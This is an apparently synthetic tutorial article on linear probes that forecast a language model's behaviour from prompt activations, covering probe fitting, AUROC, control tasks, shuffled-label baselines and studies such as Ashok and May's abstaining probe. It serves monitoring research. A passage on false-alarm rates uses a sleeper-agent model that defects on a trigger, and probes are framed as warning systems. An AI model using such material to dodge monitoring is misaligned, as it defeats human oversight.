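# Linear probes that predict a language model's later behaviour, and the controls that make them valid

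## Activations, linear probes and what it means to predict behaviour

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the numbers a neural network computes internally, to find out whether those numbers carry information about some property. In a language model, the property may concern the text, such as whether a statement is true, or what the model does later, such as whether it solves a problem, refuses a request or takes a harmful action. A probe for later behaviour uses numbers computed before the act to score how likely the act is. An operator can use such scores to save money by sending hard questions straight to a stronger model, and might be able to use them to stop a harmful action before it happens.

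Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" while studying networks that classify images. They attached a separate linear classifier to each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Training the probes does not change the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to two 2015 studies of language, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

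### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons for not using whole words: Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and new words keep appearing as the amount of text grows, so any fixed list will eventually be incomplete. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

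Jurafsky and Martin note that the standard design for language models is the transformer, a stack of layers that computes a vector at every token position. In the usual left-to-right version, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at the last token of a prompt is complete before the first token of the answer exists, so the answer cannot affect it, and a probe can use it to make a true forecast.

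The layers pass information to one another through the residual stream. At each position the stream starts as a vector that stands for the token (its embedding), and every layer adds its output to the running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the sum, leaving aside a rescaling step:

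h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the embedding, Attn_k is the output of layer k's attention part, which moves information between positions, and MLP_k is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at one position. An activation is the vector h_ℓ at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate has a special role, because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix connected to it, without changing the model's behaviour. This is a good reason to look for information along directions that combine many coordinates, as a probe does.

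Training sets a model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers, in stages. Pretraining adjusts them to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples or rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for the Olmo 3 models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then a stage on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses came next, followed by preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and then reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the stages through long documents took about 47 days and the later stages about nine.

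The boundary is less sharp than the names suggest, because the 100-billion-token stage already contained instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. The meaning of "base model" also varies. In a study of fine-tuning, it means the model before that fine-tuning, so if researchers train a finished chat model to misbehave, the chat model is the base.

### Building a probe

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure to try to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would solve a mathematics or programming problem.

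The first step is to run the model over each problem and save the residual-stream activations at each layer for the last few tokens of the prompt. These tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. They are the same for every problem, so they cannot by themselves separate easy problems from hard ones. Any difference between two problems' activations at the same layer and token must come from the text before these markers.

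The labels come from what the probed model does next. Under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable token, each problem gets one answer and one label, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With random sampling, the model may get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so Lugoloobi and colleagues draw 50 answers per problem (five for their largest model) and can use the fraction that are correct as the label. They fit separate probes for how hard people find the problem, which is a different quantity.

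Next they fit the probe, with a penalty on large weights. They use five-fold cross-validation to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty. They split the training problems into five parts, fit the probe on four, score it on the remaining one, and rotate. The final score comes from held-out problems that were not used for fitting or for making these choices. A probe fitted to activations with thousands of coordinates can easily memorise its training cases, and Alain and Bengio warned that its measurements become meaningless when that happens. For programming problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues also split the data by each model's release date, to guard against problems that were already in the model's training data.

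### Two ways to choose the weights

Every linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation x by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

z = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin set out in full, turns this score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

P(y = 1 | x) = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the usual dividing line. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible on the training cases.

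The other common method needs no fitting at all. Take the mean activation of the positive cases, μ⁺, and subtract the mean of the negative cases, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference-of-means direction θ is the mean activation of one class minus the mean activation of the other, and the score of a new activation x is θ·x. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this direction in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones.

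A two-coordinate example illustrates both methods. Suppose a model later misbehaved on three prompts, whose activations were (3, 2), (4, 4) and (5, 3), and behaved well on three others, with activations (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The means are (4, 3) and (1, 1), and their difference is θ = (3, 2). The misbehaving cases score 13, 20 and 21, and the others 5, 6 and 4. The midpoint of the means, (2.5, 2), scores 11.5, which is a natural cut-off. A new activation of (2, 4) scores 6 + 8 = 14, which is above the cut-off, so the probe predicts misbehaviour.

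Logistic regression gives a different direction. When a straight line can separate the two classes, as here, fitting without a penalty tends towards the line that leaves the widest gap between them. For these six points that line is x₁ + x₂ = 3.5, which gives the coordinates equal weight. Both probes classify all six training cases correctly, but they disagree on a new activation of (3, 1). With w = (1, 1) and b = −3.5, the logistic score is 0.5 and the probability 0.62, so this probe predicts misbehaviour. The difference-of-means score is 11, just under the cut-off, so that probe predicts good behaviour.

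The two methods disagree because the widest gap depends only on the cases nearest the border, while the means depend on every case. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can make logistic regression miss the direction along which a model represents a property when another property varies along an overlapping direction. They also give a corrected version of the difference-of-means probe, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together within each class. The correction suits new cases drawn from the same source as the training cases. In the example, it changes the direction from (3, 2) to (14, 11), which is closer to equal weights.

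### AUROC and false alarms

Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so most studies report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

Suppose a probe gives three positive cases the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four negative cases 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each positive case with each negative one makes twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four negative scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than three. Ten of the twelve pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the case is positive.

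AUROC also does not depend on how rare the behaviour is, though rarity matters a great deal for a warning system. Suppose researchers have trained a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt and then misbehaves, or "defects". It defects on 100 prompts out of 100,000, and a probe catches 95% of the defections but also flags 1% of the harmless prompts. The probe then flags 95 defections and 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so only 8.7% of its 1,094 flags are correct.

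This probe is good by the usual standard. Its AUROC is at least 0.94, because pairs with the defection above the cut-off and the harmless prompt below it are correctly ordered and make up 0.95 × 0.99 of all pairs. On a test set with equal numbers of defections and harmless prompts, about 99% of its flags at the same cut-off would be correct. For even half to be correct at the lower rate, its false alarms would have to fall from one harmless prompt in a hundred to about one in a thousand. The share of flags that are correct is called precision. Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all cut-offs and, unlike AUROC, changes with how common the behaviour is.

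### Predicting and detecting

A probe predicts behaviour only if its activations come from a token position before the behaviour occurs. If they come from the answer itself, the behaviour may already be in the text, and the probe can score highly by detecting it. Probes that predict and probes that detect can share a formula and a training method and differ only in token position, so an AUROC means little without knowing where the activations came from.

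*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) includes both detection and prediction. Its behaviour probes train on activations from real answers, while a baseline uses only activations from the prompt. Each prompt in the test has four sampled answers, and the baseline necessarily gives all four the same score. Every forecast made from a prompt alone has this limit. If a model misbehaves on half its runs of a prompt purely because of random sampling, no probe on the prompt can identify the bad runs, though a probe on the answers might identify them perfectly. The gap between prediction and detection therefore depends partly on how much the model's behaviour varies between samples.

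A probe can avoid this limit by predicting a probability instead of a single outcome. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, predict the fraction of answers that are correct. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses a linear probe partway through a model's written reasoning to estimate how likely the text so far is to end in a given behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) distinguishes such targets from the outcome of the current run. A single transcript cannot show whether a model would give the same answer if run again, or a different one if the input changed, because these are properties of many runs.

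### Four questions about a probe that works

When a probe predicts well on held-out cases, the conclusion that the model "plans" the behaviour combines four separate questions. Can the information be read from the activations? Does the probe add anything to what the words of the prompt already reveal? Did fine-tuning create the signal, or was it there before? Does the model use the signal?

A score well above chance on held-out data provides most of the evidence needed to establish readability, but researchers also check how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels (a control task).

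Activations at the end of a prompt are computed only from the prompt, so they cannot contain more information about the model's later behaviour than the prompt does. They can, however, hold that information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture, but a person would need to see the picture to recognise the danger in time. The practical test of a probe is therefore whether it predicts better than a classifier that has only the words. In the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues, a probe on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, predicted success under greedy decoding with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for a classifier on weighted word counts and 0.61 for question length. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe reached 0.68, which was lower than the 0.73 for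 question length alone.

If a probe works on a fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have created the signal, or pretraining may have created it and fine-tuning only linked it to a behaviour. Only a comparison with the base model can distinguish these cases. A comparison with an untrained model may also be needed, because even random layers can make a probe more accurate. Alain and Bengio put probes on a handwritten-digit network that still had its initial random weights, and passing the images through its layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

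A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, so the training procedure does not tie the probe's direction to the model's output. Information left over from earlier processing can remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it. Researchers test for use by changing the activations along the probe's direction while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues argue that a warning system can do without this test, since it needs only a signal that accompanies the danger. The system then depends on the signal and the danger also occurring together on untested prompts.

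## What theory says a probe's score can show

Some limits on what a probe's score can show follow from mathematics alone and hold for any model. The simplest is that a probe's score on its training prompts is meaningless when an activation has more coordinates than there are prompts.

### Perfect fits to arbitrary labels

Suppose a probe is trained on 1,000 prompts whose activations have 4,096 coordinates each. The matrix X holds the activations, one row per prompt, and the vector y holds the labels, +1 for prompts that led to misbehaviour and −1 for the rest. Any weight vector w that solves Xw = y classifies every training prompt correctly. Xw = y is a system of 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the system has a solution for every possible y, so a probe can fit the training labels perfectly even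 if they were assigned by coin toss.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens as the number of points grows, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that p points in N dimensions are in general position, so that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to divide them into two labelled classes. The number of these labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly is

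C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

The derivation adds points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points extends to one or two separable labellings that include the new point. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the labellings extend to two. Therefore C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1). On a plane, for example, a line through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

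With no more points than dimensions, the formula gives 2^p, so every labelling is separable. With exactly twice as many points as dimensions, half of them are. In high dimensions the change around that halfway point is abrupt. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 prompts, half of those of 8,192 and about 1% of those of 8,400. (The constant b acts as one extra coordinate and barely changes these figures.)

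Real activations often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, which reduces the number of prompts a probe can memorise, but memorisation is still a problem in practice. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looked for representations of future continuations inside a language model, fitted one probe to 2,625 training cases with 5,376 coordinates each, and reports that its probes could overfit substantially. Testing on held-out prompts can reveal memorisation. If the labels are coin tosses, a probe's expected accuracy on new prompts is 50% however well it fits its training set, because the new labels are unrelated to the fitted weights.

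### The data-processing inequality

A good held-out score shows that the activations carry information about the label, though never more than the prompt does.

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H. For a yes-or-no label Y, the entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information between the label and the prompt S is the uncertainty that seeing the prompt removes: I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S). An activation is a function f(S) of the prompt, and by the data-processing inequality no function can add information:

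I(Y; f(S)) ≤ I(Y; S)

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the two sides are equal. They assumed that every text has a different representation, because two texts would almost never have exactly the same representation in a continuous space. Some function then maps each representation back to its text, and applying the inequality to that function gives the reverse inequality, I(Y; S) ≤ I(Y; f(S)).

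Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the assumption for the last-token activation of standard left-to-right transformers. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a smooth function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. For any two prompts, they can construct weights that give different activations, so the second case applies. Random initial weights therefore almost surely give different prompts different activations, and they prove that gradient descent preserves this. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model they tested. From the activations at all positions of one layer of GPT-2 Small,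 their algorithm recovered 20-token prompts without error.

The theorem holds for random initial weights as well as trained ones, so the presence of information cannot distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would provide insight into language but not into the representations. Likewise, a perfect probe for misbehaviour would show which prompts lead to it but not how the model's activations represent it.

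### Accessible information

Actual probes are far from perfect, and this is why they can be informative. A linear probe measures how much of the information is accessible to a linear probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the idea precise, starting from the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages contain the enemy's plans in full, but nobody can use them without the means to decrypt them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes:

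I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the family V can achieve when given X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the true label. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that are not given X. If V contains every possible predictor, the definition reduces to ordinary mutual information.

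Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt has exactly one of two features, a and b. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally common. The pair (a, b) determines whether the model misbehaves, so it holds a full bit of information about the behaviour. But a linear probe on (a, b) can do no better than predict a 50% chance of misbehaviour every time, so its usable information is zero. If a later layer adds a third coordinate equal to a × b, a linear probe can extract the whole bit by computing a + b − 2ab, which is 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise. The new coordinate makes the information usable to a linear probe. It adds no information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) stresses about features in general.

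Limited data also restricts how much information a probe can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information for a predictor that has seen only a finite number of examples. Processing the predictor's input can also increase this quantity.

Xu and colleagues show that usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear regression with a cap on the size of the weights, they prove that, with high probability, the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound depends on the length of the activation vectors but not directly on how many coordinates they have. This helps explain how a probe with a penalty on large weights can do well on new prompts even when the activation vectors have more coordinates than there are training prompts.

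The choice of probe depends on which kind of information a researcher wants to measure. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most powerful probe available because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is correct, but their own theorem already establishes that the mutual information equals the information in the text. They accept that ease of extraction may be more interesting to measure and urge researchers to define it properly.

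Their experiment shows that probes can fail to extract information that a model's vectors contain. They used neural-network probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT, an early transformer, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory, BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's, because they identify the word. Yet the estimates for BERT were higher in only five languages and slightly lower in the other six.

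### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can make almost any information look accessible in a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word in English newspaper text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using activations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. "Love" would have the same tag whether it was a noun or a verb. Since the tags are arbitrary, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

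| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | First | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | First | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On ELMo's first layer, a small neural network with 1,000 hidden units beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real part-of-speech tags and by more than 21 points on the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's score that ELMo organises words by part of speech. Cutting the hidden units to 10 removed much of the network's capacity to memorise and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

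A probe on the first layer is slightly more accurate but clearly less selective than one on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can use it to predict each word's usual tag.

Pimentel and colleagues find it odd to favour probes that memorise poorly, because memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They propose comparing the activations with a version that keeps only the word's identity. Belinkov cites later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in experiments.

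Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raise a more damaging objection in *Probing via Prompting*, which is that control accuracy depends on the activations a probe reads as well as on the probe. They compared GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. The control accuracy of a logistic regression probe fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one. They also tried a method with no separate classifier, which trains a prefix that gets the language model to output the tag. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

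Selectivity also ranked the methods misleadingly. On the trained model, selectivity was 19.8 for the prefix method and 40.8 for logistic regression, which suggests that the prefix method learns more by itself. But on the random-weight copy, the prefix method scored only 13.1% on the real tags, while logistic regression scored 38.8%. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.6%.

So control accuracy depends on both the probe and the activations. It is a fair way to compare two probes on the same activations, as in the first three rows of the table. Subtracting it from a probe's score does not isolate the model's contribution, and a difference in selectivity between two layers or two models is hard to interpret.

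Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This is a problem for behaviour probes because a word recurs thousands of times in a dataset but a prompt usually appears once, so the probe cannot reuse a label it has memorised for that prompt. The nearest equivalent would be to give a random label to each template or topic that recurs across prompts. A high score on those labels would indicate that the probe can recognise the template or topic and recall its label.

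### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as the accuracy it reaches. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels and wants to send the labels, in as few bits as possible, to Bob, who has only the activations. If Bob had the same trained probe as Alice, she could send each label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the true label, so confident correct predictions would take few bits. Bob does not have the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey it.

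The online version of the code pays this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For K classes, a first block of t₁ labels and later blocks B₂, B₃, …, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − log₂ p₁(B₂) − log₂ p₂(B₃) − …

where p₁ is the probe trained on the first block, p₂ the probe trained on the first two, and so on.

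Suppose Alice has to send the yes-or-no labels for 16 prompts, which would take 16 bits without a probe. She sends the first four labels for 4 bits. A probe trained on those four gives each of the next four true labels a probability of 0.8, so each takes 0.32 bits. Retrained on all eight, it gives each of the last eight a probability of 0.95, so each takes 0.07 bits. The code length is 4 + 1.3 + 0.6 = 5.9 bits. For a property that is harder to learn, the probe trained on four labels might give each true label a probability of only 0.5, and the probe trained on eight might reach only 0.6. The code length is then 4 + 4 + 5.9 = 13.9 bits. After training on all 16 prompts, the probes for the two properties might be equally accurate, but the second code is longer because that property took far more examples to learn.

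A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. A weight needs fewer bits if the probe still works when that weight is specified less precisely. The two codes gave closely matching results when Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment. Accuracy and code length differed most clearly at ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. The probe there was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the variational code for the random tags was much longer, at 267,000 bits against 163,000. Code length correctly showed which task was easier for all ten probe designs tested at this layer, whereas accuracy gave the wrong answer for eight.

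Code length still depends on the particular probe, model and dataset. It improves on accuracy by measuring how hard the labels were to learn, but labels that follow the prompt's wording can be very easy to learn.

### Shuffled labels

A simpler control, which works for prompts as well as words, is to shuffle the training labels, refit the probe with the same settings and score it on test prompts that keep their true labels. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and labels but leaves the overall mix of labels unchanged (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026). *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this test to check that a held-out score does not come from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure alone.

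Probes trained on shuffled labels usually score close to chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task averaged 33.2% across 13 models with shuffled labels, against 69% to 91% with real ones. *To See or To Please* (2026) gave random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three models that process images and text. Probes trained on these labels reached at most 53% accuracy in cross-validation at any layer of any model. The same kind of probe distinguished real images from noise with at least 99% accuracy, and the random-label result shows that it did not succeed simply because it could separate any two groups of activations.

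Choosing the best of many layers can give a probe a high score by chance. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes to predict whether models answered medical questions correctly. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it reached 0.622 for one model and style of question. Probes trained on the true labels scored 0.71 to 0.77, well above that level, whereas a best-layer score of 0.60 could have arisen by chance.

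The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on each shuffled copy and compare the best real score with the best score from each copy. If activations and labels were not associated, the real score would beat all the scores from 99 shuffled copies at most 1% of the time.

Passing this shuffled-label test shows that an association exists, but not what produces it. The medical study therefore goes too far in concluding that the probe reads a correctness signal rather than spurious structure. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to the activations, but also their link to the prompt's length, topic and vocabulary, so a probe that had learned only to detect long questions would fall to chance as well. Ruling this out requires a text-only baseline or a test on new kinds of prompts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses both, comparing the probe with one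 trained on lexical features and leaving whole types of scenario out of training.

A shuffled-label control can also miss the effect of near-duplicate prompts. If two versions of a prompt fall on opposite sides of the train-test split, the probe can match one to the other, which inflates its score on the real labels. Shuffling labels prompt by prompt hides this problem because the two versions get unrelated labels. Giving all versions of a prompt the same random label would reveal it. Hewitt and Liang's control task similarly gives every occurrence of a word the same random label.

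### Random directions

Another baseline replaces the probe's direction with a random one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied whether probes can distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. For each layer, it drew each coordinate of a vector from a normal distribution, scaled the vector to length one and scored the test activations along it. Over ten repetitions, AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the real probes reached 0.7 or more.

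In such a test, the spread of the scores shows whether the two classes differ so much that almost any direction separates them. If they did, individual random directions would score far above or below an AUROC of 0.5. In this study they clustered tightly around 0.5, which rules out that possibility. The average score can't show this, because random directions average 0.5 on any data. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, and both directions are equally likely to be drawn.

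A probe can easily outscore a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/64. Suppose the activations vary equally in all directions within each class, and the means of the two classes lie three standard deviations apart. The direction between the means then has an AUROC of 0.98, while a typical random direction scores within about 0.01 of 0.5. Because a random direction isn't fitted, this comparison also can't show whether the fitting procedure inflates scores, which a shuffled-label test can.

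### The ceiling set by sampling

Random variation between runs also limits how accurate a probe on the prompt can be, because the probe gives every run sampled from that prompt the same score.

If a model misbehaves on 70% of runs of a prompt, predicting misbehaviour is right on 70% of runs and predicting good behaviour is right on 30%. No probe that reads the prompt can do better in the long run, whatever its design and however much data it has. In general, if p(x) is the chance of misbehaviour on prompt x, the best possible accuracy on that prompt is

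max(p(x), 1 − p(x))

and the ceiling for a dataset is the average of this quantity over its prompts. It is lowest for prompts near 50%. Under greedy decoding, p(x) is 0 or 1 and the ceiling is 100%.

AUROC has a ceiling too. Suppose the model misbehaves on 70% of runs for half the prompts and on 10% for the other half. The best possible accuracy is 80%, the average of 70% and 90%. The best possible ordering ranks every prompt in the first half above every prompt in the second, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. A probe that scored 0.81 here would have extracted all the information the prompt contains about the outcome, although a probe with the same score on a task with fixed outcomes could still improve a lot.

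Researchers can estimate the ceiling by running each prompt several times, but with few runs the estimate is too high. If the model misbehaves on a prompt exactly half the time, the true ceiling is 50%. But five runs can never split evenly and often split four to one, so the more common outcome makes up 69% of them on average, which becomes the estimated ceiling.

Predicting the rate of misbehaviour avoids this ceiling, but the labels become noisy because each rate is estimated from a limited number of runs. If the true rate for a prompt is 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 runs and about 20 points with five. With five runs, even a probe that predicted the true rate perfectly would appear to make errors of about 20 points.

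### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

When the prompt determines a property, the least likely explanation for a low probe score is that the property is absent from the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". Belinkov notes, however, that researchers have often read a low score as a sign that the property is absent, or at least not usable. The behaviour may vary at random between runs, in which case even the full text of the prompt could not predict it. Otherwise, the probe failed to extract information that was there.

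A linear probe may fail because the information has a form it cannot detect, as in the two-feature example above. Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical dependencies, the links between each word and the word it modifies or completes. Replacing their simplest probe with a network of two hidden layers raised accuracy from 89.0% to 93.9%. Selectivity fell from 6.6 to 1.9, so greater capacity to memorise may account for some of the gain. In the medical study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, a neural-network probe improved AUROC by only 0.037 on average on held-out facts. A more powerful probe is worth trying after a linear probe fails, but it does not always detect much more information.

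The probe may also have read the wrong layer or token position, or been trained on too few examples. *Before the Choice* found no support for its main hypothesis about future continuations, but it included controls to test whether its method was sensitive enough to detect anything. The score on one of these controls rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. A researcher who stopped at 218 cases could easily have mistaken a shortage of data for an absence of signal. According to the study, even the highest score does not guarantee that the probe could detect every kind of content it was meant to find.

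## Predicting answers and actions before the model starts writing

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In several studies of models that had not been trained to misbehave, linear probes on the prompt's activations predicted the final answer or action before this reasoning began. Many of the predictions were very accurate, but most of the studies did not check whether a classifier given only the words of the prompt could have done as well.

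### A probe that can abstain

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B on 27 text-classification datasets. Some contained multiple-choice questions, which Ashok and May reduced to two options each. For others, the model had to classify a text's sentiment, topic or toxicity, or judge whether a claim was supported. They prompted the model to write an explanation before its answer. For example, one question was whether osteoclasts deposit bone or break it down, and the first words of the model's explanation could have led to either option.

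The researchers saved the activation at the last token of each prompt, after layer 18 of 32, and fitted a linear probe to predict the answer the model would eventually give, whether or not it was correct. The probe beat chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets, but its accuracy varied widely. It reached 88% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and did much worse on medical exam questions.

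Ashok and May therefore let the probe abstain. If its confidence reaches a threshold q, the system returns the probe's prediction and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model writes its explanation and answer as usual. They set q with validation prompts that they had not used to train the probe. If c is the probability the probe gives to its preferred answer, q is the lowest threshold that satisfies

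(correct predictions with c ≥ q) / (all predictions with c ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

If no threshold satisfies this, the probe always abstains.

Suppose there are twelve validation prompts. The probe is right on the nine where it is most confident, wrong on the next two (c = 0.71 and 0.65), and right on the last (c = 0.58). With q = 0.71, it makes ten predictions and nine are correct, which meets the 90% target. Lowering q to 0.65 gives nine correct out of eleven, and lowering it to 0.58 gives ten out of twelve, both below the target. The threshold is therefore 0.71.

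Ashok and May describe this as conformal prediction and claim a provable guarantee, but standard conformal prediction works differently. It gives each validation case an error score, such as one minus the probability the probe assigned to the true label. With 99 validation cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the method predicts the set of all labels that score at or below the cut-off, and a set with two labels amounts to an abstention. If the new case comes from the same source, its true label's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores (the 99 validation scores and its own), so the set contains the true label at least 90% of the time.

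That guarantee applies to all cases together, not specifically to those where the probe gives a single answer. With two possible answers, 80% of the sets might contain both and so could not be wrong. Half of the single-answer sets could then be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Ashok and May's rule does aim for accuracy among the predictions the system makes, but the standard theorem does not cover it. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes also tends to select thresholds that pass by luck. In one of their later tests, accuracy on new prompts fell to 84%.

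Across the 27 datasets, the system still cut the number of times the model had to run by 65% on average, though by only 4.7% in the worst case. Accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points on average and never fell by more than 1.34. It could rise because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong, and when such a question has only two options, the probe's prediction is the correct answer. When Ashok and May trained the probes for multiple-choice and sentiment tasks only on other datasets, the system cut model runs by 81% on average, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

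These savings are relative to full written reasoning. The preprint reports no comparison with asking the model to answer immediately, which would also save most of the writing, or with a text-only classifier. A classifier based on word counts can often distinguish a favourable review from a hostile one, or a sports article from a business article, so on such datasets it might predict the model's answers nearly as well with much less computation. Two-option science questions would be harder for such a classifier.

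### Refusals, format errors and wrong answers

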